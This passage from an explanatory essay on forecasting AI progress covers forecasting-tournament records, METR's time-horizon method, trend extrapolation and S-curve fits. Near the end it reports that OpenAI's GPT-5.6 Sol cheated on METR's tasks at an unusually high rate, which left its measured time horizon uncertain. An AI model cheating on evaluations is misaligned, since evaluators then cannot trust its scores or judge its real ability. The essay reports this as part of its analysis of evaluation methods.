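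The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. It is hard to tell from this whether the AI experts knew something useful or specialists are more optimistic about their own technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

FRI also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long-term risks, so a good score on the 2024 questions does little to show whose views about 2100 to trust. A harder test will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

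### The no-change rule and the trend rule

FRI compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one for each meaning of "more of the same". The first predicts that a quantity will keep its current value and that an event that has not happened will not happen. The second continues the current trend. If a quantity was 40 last year and is 50 now, the first algorithm gives 50 for next year, and the second gives 60 if it adds the same amount again.

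Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

As in Tetlock's project, the choice of questions favoured the rules. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, and others were about quantities that change slowly. On a short list of unlikely events, a rule of always predicting "never" will usually score better than a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 60% chance that none of them will happen (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and a forecaster who says 5% every time gets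 0.0025. The forecaster scores better if at least one event happens.

The same effect appears with quantities that change slowly. The amount of carbon dioxide captured by direct air capture stayed tiny, so a forecast of little change would have been far more accurate than the median forecasts.

This result supports simple rules, but it is weak evidence about AI. The overall score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and weapons, and assuming no change would have done worst on the AI questions. A trend rule would also have done poorly on some of them. In the summer of 2022, a straight line through the last two MATH records, 6.9% and 50.3%, would have reached 100% in about a year. The actual score a year later was 69.6%. For an olympiad gold medal, there was no series of past scores to extrapolate.

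### One-year forecasts for 2025

The best evidence that people can forecast AI progress well comes from the AI Digest survey. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
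| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

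Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. This is much better than the results from 2022, but the forecasters were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the actual score, but this is less impressive because it was partly the result of two groups being wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024. That median was about 30 points too low, and forecasts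 made after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

The forecasters were off by 20 points on Cybench. Few gave reasons, but Epoch AI found two common ones among those who did. Some said the tasks looked hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous. This second reason is a broken-leg argument, meaning one that uses special facts about a case to depart from the trend, and here it made the forecasts worse.

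The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and about $6.4 billion would have been better. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the better starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

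Participants could also give 80% intervals. About 87% of the intervals for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, so participants were not overconfident on those benchmarks, but only 58% of the intervals for revenue did.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The two groups could make similar benchmark forecasts while disagreeing about what the results mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil has a longer timeline less because he expects slow benchmark progress than because he doubts that high scores bring AGI closer. Predicting next year's scores accurately therefore does not settle which of them is right.

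### The record in 2026

LEAP's early forecasts have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

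A reader of FRI's post pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added less to what AI systems could collectively do than the scores suggest. FRI nonetheless counted the forecast as a substantial underestimate, and the margin is large enough that one or two problems more or fewer would not change that.

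In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, scored his own and other people's predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

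| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
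| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd judged his own forecasts harshly, although they were better than most. In March 2025 he published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would imply by the end of 2026. He now judges that about three of them were on track and three or four were too low. At the time it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He presented these numbers as extrapolations, but his judgement about which trend to believe determined them.

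Three of his five formal LEAP forecasts were inside his stated range, and two were much too low. He predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic. He also predicted no large effect on employment or economic output, which has been correct so far. He chose the questions in his review himself, so it is less reliable than a tournament in which someone else sets the questions in advance.

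Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated the proof yet, and that may take years, so a strict judge would not yet count the problem as solved.

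Forecasters also disagreed about when AI would match them at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had claimed parity on the institute's own test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. Cowen's forecast looks much closer than Silver's, although Good Judgment disputes that its superforecasters have lost their lead.

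LEAP's panelists have gained experience, but their long-range forecasts are still far from those of the AI companies. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The panel's forecasts of benchmark progress have been too low, which is some reason to expect AGI sooner, but only if progress on benchmarks carries over to whole occupations.

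*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. But according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University study* (2026), the crowds gave technological events too high a probability on average. This may be because many such questions concern products and deadlines, and a company can delay a launch, whereas a benchmark record needs only one developer to succeed.

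Individual forecasts show the same divide between technical progress and its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. The 2021 scenario correctly predicted the rise of chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo credits the successes largely to extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

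### Why the forecasts ran low

One likely cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000. Most answers were less than a tenth of that. People did badly with graphs as well as with numbers, and explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their estimates. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more points from the series did not help either.

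The error grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose an AI system's time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, so it rose by about 0.7 hours in the past year. A forecaster who adds that same amount each year expects 1.7 hours after one year, when the trend gives 3.3, and 3.1 hours after three years, when the trend gives 35. This bias should therefore affect forecasts of 2030 far more than forecasts of next December, which fits the better results in the one-year survey.

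Exponential growth bias cannot explain the whole forecasting record. Wagenaar's participants were guessing by eye, whereas people who follow AI often see its trends on logarithmic charts. Forecasters in FRI's tournament were willing to predict explosive growth, since they expected an enormous rise in direct air capture. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey correctly multiplied revenue by a growth factor, but their forecasts were wrong because the factor itself rose.

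Todd suggests another cause from his own mistakes, which is that he had treated every percentage point on a score as equally hard to gain. He now thinks that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts the first rise as only two points will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% next instead of 20%.

Odds make this more precise and also work near the top of the scale. The odds of a score are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, so 2% is odds of 1 to 49 and 4% is odds of 1 to 24, about twice as high. If each step of equal progress doubles the odds, one step raises a score of 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, and 90% only to 95%. Scores therefore rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end, although the underlying rate of progress never changes. Forecasters who first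 see a benchmark when scores are near zero see little movement just before scores start to rise fastest.

The first MATH forecast suggests the limits of this explanation. The forecasters predicted a rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, which would have doubled the odds of a correct answer, a sizeable improvement even on the odds scale. The actual rise, to 50.3%, multiplied the odds by almost 14. Thinking in odds would have made the forecast look bolder than it did in percentage points, but it would not have helped the forecasters foresee Minerva.

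## How to extrapolate a trend in AI progress

Extrapolating a trend takes seven steps.

1. Choose a quantity that people have measured in the same way for several years.
2. Choose a scale on which its past values lie close to a straight line.
3. Choose how many years of data to use.
4. Fit the line.
5. Check the residuals, which are the gaps between the data points and the line. They should look random.
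6. Continue the line to the date in question.
7. Attach an interval that reflects how far off the projection could be.

Fitting and continuing the line is arithmetic. The other steps require judgement, and for AI the choice of years can change the answer severalfold.

### Quantity and scale

Most benchmarks do not stay useful long enough to show a trend. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also describe contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. The time horizon stays useful for longer because its tasks range from one second to about 30 hours of human work, so forecasters can use it to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with systems released six years later.

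A logarithmic scale suits quantities without an upper limit. For percentages, a forecaster can use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. On this scale, a second jump as large as Minerva's in 2022 would have taken the best MATH score from 50.3% to about 93%. The best score a year later was 69.6%. A trend based on only two data points is still unreliable when log-odds are used.

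An exponentially growing quantity follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

where H₀ is the value on a starting date t₀ and D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + (t − t₀)/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. A forecaster can therefore fit a straight line to the logarithms and get the doubling time from its slope. For example, a slope of 0.00483 doublings per day means one doubling every 207 days.

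### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, takes eight hours.

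The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If a task had no usable human time, the researchers estimated one. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or failure.

For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

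p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the system has a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. This is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

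A 60-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish such tasks much sooner than people do. A system can also be reliable on some hour-long tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

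Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They computed the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

They were more confident in this slope than in any single system's horizon. If the sample contains unusually easy tasks, the estimated horizon of every system will be too long, which raises the whole line but leaves its slope about the same.

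### A worked projection

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a measured horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon should double 346/207 = 1.67 times over that period, growing by a factor of 3.2 to 191 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the test to 228 tasks, gives shorter doubling times of 130.8 days for systems released since 2023 and 88.6 days for those released since 2024. The table continues all three trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes, with all horizons in minutes.

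| System | Released | 207 days | 131 days | 89 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 79 | 89 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 143 | 216 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 255 | 508 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 | 375 | 899 | 719 |

The 89-day trend comes closest to the Opus 4.6 result, but nobody could have made that forecast in early 2025. METR calculated the 131-day and 89-day figures in January 2026, from data that already covered most of the period, including Opus 4.5, so only the Opus 4.6 result was new.

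In March 2026, METR also removed an unintended term from its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 comes from the corrected method, while the 60-minute starting point and the two shorter doubling times come from the old one. Under the old method, Opus 4.6 could have scored as much as 900 minutes.

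In March 2025 a forecaster had METR's original finding of one doubling about every seven months, which is close to the 207 days in a revised version of the paper that includes o3. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, METR also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, although only six data points supported this. The faster pace gives between 290 and 830 minutes for February 2026. This range includes the actual result, but a forecaster had good reason to give the faster pace less weight than the six-year trend.

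The interval around the seven-month trend was far too narrow. Its ends, doubling times of 166 and 240 days, give predicted horizons of 254 and 163 minutes, and the measured horizon was almost three times the higher figure. The interval accounted for the limited sample of tasks and attempts, but not for a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the results would apply to real work.

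### Which years to use

A trend fitted to a longer period uses more data and averages out more noise, but it takes longer to reflect a change of pace. A few unusual systems can dominate a trend fitted to a short period. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading systems from 2024 and early 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend for those years.

Residuals can show when an old trend no longer fits. o3 was so far above the long-run line that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.006). All four systems in the table are above the 207-day projection, by a factor that grows from 1.7 to 3.8. This growing gap suggests that the slope is wrong, whereas a single result above the line could be luck.

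This was harder to see at the time. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. All three were above the seven-month line, but o3 and GPT-5 were not far above it. In November 2025, METR still described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes as on-trend. The interval for that estimate ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide enough to be consistent with several different trends.

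Changing the tasks also changed the estimated pace. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, though most of the systems were the same in both estimates. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new tasks better, but part of the apparent speed-up since the original paper comes from the change of tasks.

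A forecaster can test a choice of period by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did with technology costs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one trend from 2019 and another from 2023. As a separate check, it fits the trend only to systems released before the breakthrough in coding agents and compares the projection with later results. The paper treats this as a test of the earlier trend, not as evidence that the trend will continue.

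The choice of period matters more as the forecast gets longer. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in mid-2029. Rearranging the formula gives the date as t = t₀ + D × log₂(target/H₀). Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours. It would get there in April 2028 with a doubling time of 207 days, in June 2027 with 131 days, and in January 2027 with 89 days.

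Evidence from 2026 favours the faster trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster who now works at METR, calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the leading model by the end of 2026. By May, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

### How wide to make the interval

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond worked out how large a trend forecast's errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year lowers the expected cost in every later year. In an ordinary regression, a good year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. The random walk gave more accurate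 forecasts than the regression on average, especially over short periods.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects τ years ahead from the latest value. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

- The shocks over the next τ years are unknown. If a single year's shock has variance K², their sum has variance τK².
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, with variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

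The forecaster must also estimate K from the same *m* changes, which adds a correction. The expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is now the estimated value and *m* must be greater than 3.

Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes in the time horizon, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For a forecast four years ahead, the expected squared error is 0.25 × 5/3 × (4 + 16/6) = 2.8. The typical error is the square root of this, 1.67 doublings, or a factor of 3.2 in either direction. If the central projection is 1,000 hours, this range runs from about 315 to 3,200 hours. For a forecast one year ahead, the typical error is a factor of 1.6.

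Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from many past dates. Errors grew with τ much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Fast years and slow years each tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out more slowly than independent shocks would. Doubling the squared error in the example widens the range to a factor of about five in either direction.

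Adding data on production would not narrow the range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law, which uses cumulative production, were only slightly better than forecasts from time alone. When one method's forecast was badly wrong, the other's usually was too.

Applying the formula to AI requires some caution because it assumes constant drift, and the time horizon's growth rate appears to have changed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts based on more past years were more accurate, up to 16 years, the most they could test widely, as one would expect from a stable process. Someone who therefore used all of METR's data in early 2025 would have chosen the slower trend, and their forecast would have been much too low.

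The yearly variation may also be larger than half a doubling. Technologies that improved faster varied more from year to year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, and the standard deviation of its yearly changes was about as large as the average change. The time horizon has grown even faster than that cost fell.

### When the tests run out

The starting value in a projection is also uncertain, increasingly so for the newest systems. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the other lengths are estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as "nearly saturated".

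*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview as the last on METR's chart. That result was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A few tasks can change a recent system's horizon a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out those with public descriptions and solutions. Most of the gap came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's researcher thought the result mainly showed how noisy the measure is. Growth from 60 minutes to the higher figure in 346 days implies a doubling every 97 days, while growth to the lower figure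 implies one every 122 days.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its performance improves. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and a gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

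Developers may also affect the measure, sometimes without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's data has only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company that trains its system on similar problems could raise the system's horizon much more than its general ability.

Cheating produced the largest uncertainty so far. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. R&D World gives the results of three ways of treating those attempts:

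| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than two and a half years of progress if the doubling time is 207 days and more than a year if it is 89 days. There is a good argument for METR's usual rule, since a user wants the task done and not just a passing score. But the lowest figure may understate the system's ability, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the system could have done the task honestly.

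### Whether the time horizon measures what people care about

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon is useful only if the time a person needs for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

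This weakens comparisons of pace between periods more than it weakens the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's general ability without assuming a straight-line link between task length and difficulty, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. But the link may not hold beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump with little real improvement.

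METR's tasks also differ from most paid work in that they are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored by software. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Progress on such tasks may therefore be faster than elsewhere. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and criticises the small, unrepresentative sample of people whose completion times are used to measure task length.

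Kwa and colleagues found direct evidence that it matters whose times are measured. On real software issues at METR, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict.

A gap like that need not change a forecast by much. If AI's horizon on real work is shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, it reaches any given length later by D × log₂(factor), where D is the doubling time. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by about 1.9 years if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about ten months if it doubles every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that their conclusion would hold even with a tenfold error in the measurements.

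The argument fails if the gap grows. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness, such as changing conditions or limited resources. Systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is some evidence that the gap is constant, although even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

In other fields the gap is larger. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which is a delay of three to four years at the 207-day doubling time. The measure may not work at all in some fields. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, even though better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

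A 50% success rate is too low for much of the work people would like to delegate, and some tasks are only worth automating at success rates above 98%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, but its current set has 228 tasks in total.

It is unclear what a time horizon of months or years means. People usually work on projects of that length together, with feedback from managers and colleagues, but none of METR's tasks involves ongoing interaction with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace an employee who gets the usual supervision, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's data are consistent with both readings, so two forecasters could extend the same trend line to the same date and still disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by then.

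## How trends slow, stop or speed up

The most common objection to extending a trend line is that nothing grows exponentially forever. A curve that starts out exponential and then flattens is called an S-curve, or sigmoid. For example, an epidemic spreads faster and faster until few people are left to infect, and then new cases fall. Technologies can follow the same pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

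The objection is correct, but a forecaster needs to know when the flattening will come, and early data are almost no help with that.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If E is the value that unlimited exponential growth would have reached by some date, and L is the ceiling, the logistic curve's value on that date is

S = E / (1 + E/L)

While E is small compared with L, the divisor is close to 1 and the two curves almost coincide.

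| Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Its growth rate, as a share of the original | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | 91 | 91% | 99 |
| 500 | 333 | 67% | 476 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 909 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 20% | 2,857 |

When the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is at 91. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, that is a lag of about one month. Time horizon measurements are far too noisy to show a lag that small. For example, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too wide to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve already at half its ceiling. Combining several measurements helps, but the gap must still be larger than the noise.

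The growth rate of a logistic curve is its original rate multiplied by (1 − S/L), where S is the current value and L is the ceiling. When growth has slowed to half its original rate, the quantity can double only once more. If the ceiling is three times the latest value, the growth rate has fallen by only a third so far, which could easily be missed in a few noisy data points. An exponential that doubles every seven months triples in 11 months, so even a trend with no visible bend could be running into its ceiling within a year.

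For the same reason, the ceiling is hard to calculate from the early part of a curve. Ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 fit the first rows of the table about equally well, so small errors in the data determine which one the fitting procedure produces.

### The plateau fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An earlier S-curve fit by Kwa and colleagues had put the inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, far in the future. The new fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

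A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original results were 94 minutes for o3, shortly before the inflection date, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, shortly after it, so a curve that passes close to both must level off between about 190 and 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, and the horizons of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were much longer still. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of misidentified sigmoids.

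Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% counts 1,600 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by 10%. The few models released since late 2024 therefore determined almost all of the curve's shape. Over such a short period, exponential growth and the middle of an S-curve both look nearly straight, so they are hard to tell apart.

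On the data used to fit it, the S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential, but it failed almost at once. Ge and colleagues had warned that the comparison was unfair, because the two methods minimised different kinds of error and they had no later data to test either curve on. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

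Their paper also models a system's time horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. The first is the ability of the base language model, and the second is "reasoning", which developers add by training the model to work through a problem in written steps. The fit put the inflection point of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

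On this view, AI progress is like the airspeed record, and growth continues only if each new technology arrives before the last one is exhausted. The forecast then depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues accept that curve fitting cannot predict this. Opus 4.6 was already far above the path that both curves shared. It is hard to check whether time horizons flattened after July, because METR's tasks no longer measure them reliably at that level, but the index scores discussed below kept rising into the autumn.

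### Forecasts that growth was about to level off

Forecasters of solar power made a similar mistake for years. A. E. Hoekstra has charted the solar projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* against what happened. As Astral Codex Ten describes the chart, each edition projected that installations would level off at around the latest figure, but they kept growing at much the same rate. If yearly installations grow by 25% a year, a forecast of no growth is too low by a factor of three after five years.

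Forecasters have made the same error with a falling trend. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declining birth rates would soon stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling at a steady pace. In both cases the forecasters knew that the trend could not continue forever, but they expected it to end soon after they were writing. Pessimism about technology therefore does not fully explain the error.

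These examples are all failed forecasts, so they cannot show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong. Airspeed did level off, and direct air capture hardly grew at all, although participants in FRI's tournament expected it to grow rapidly. But the solar record does show that knowing growth must stop eventually is a poor reason to expect it to stop next year.

### How long a trend lasts

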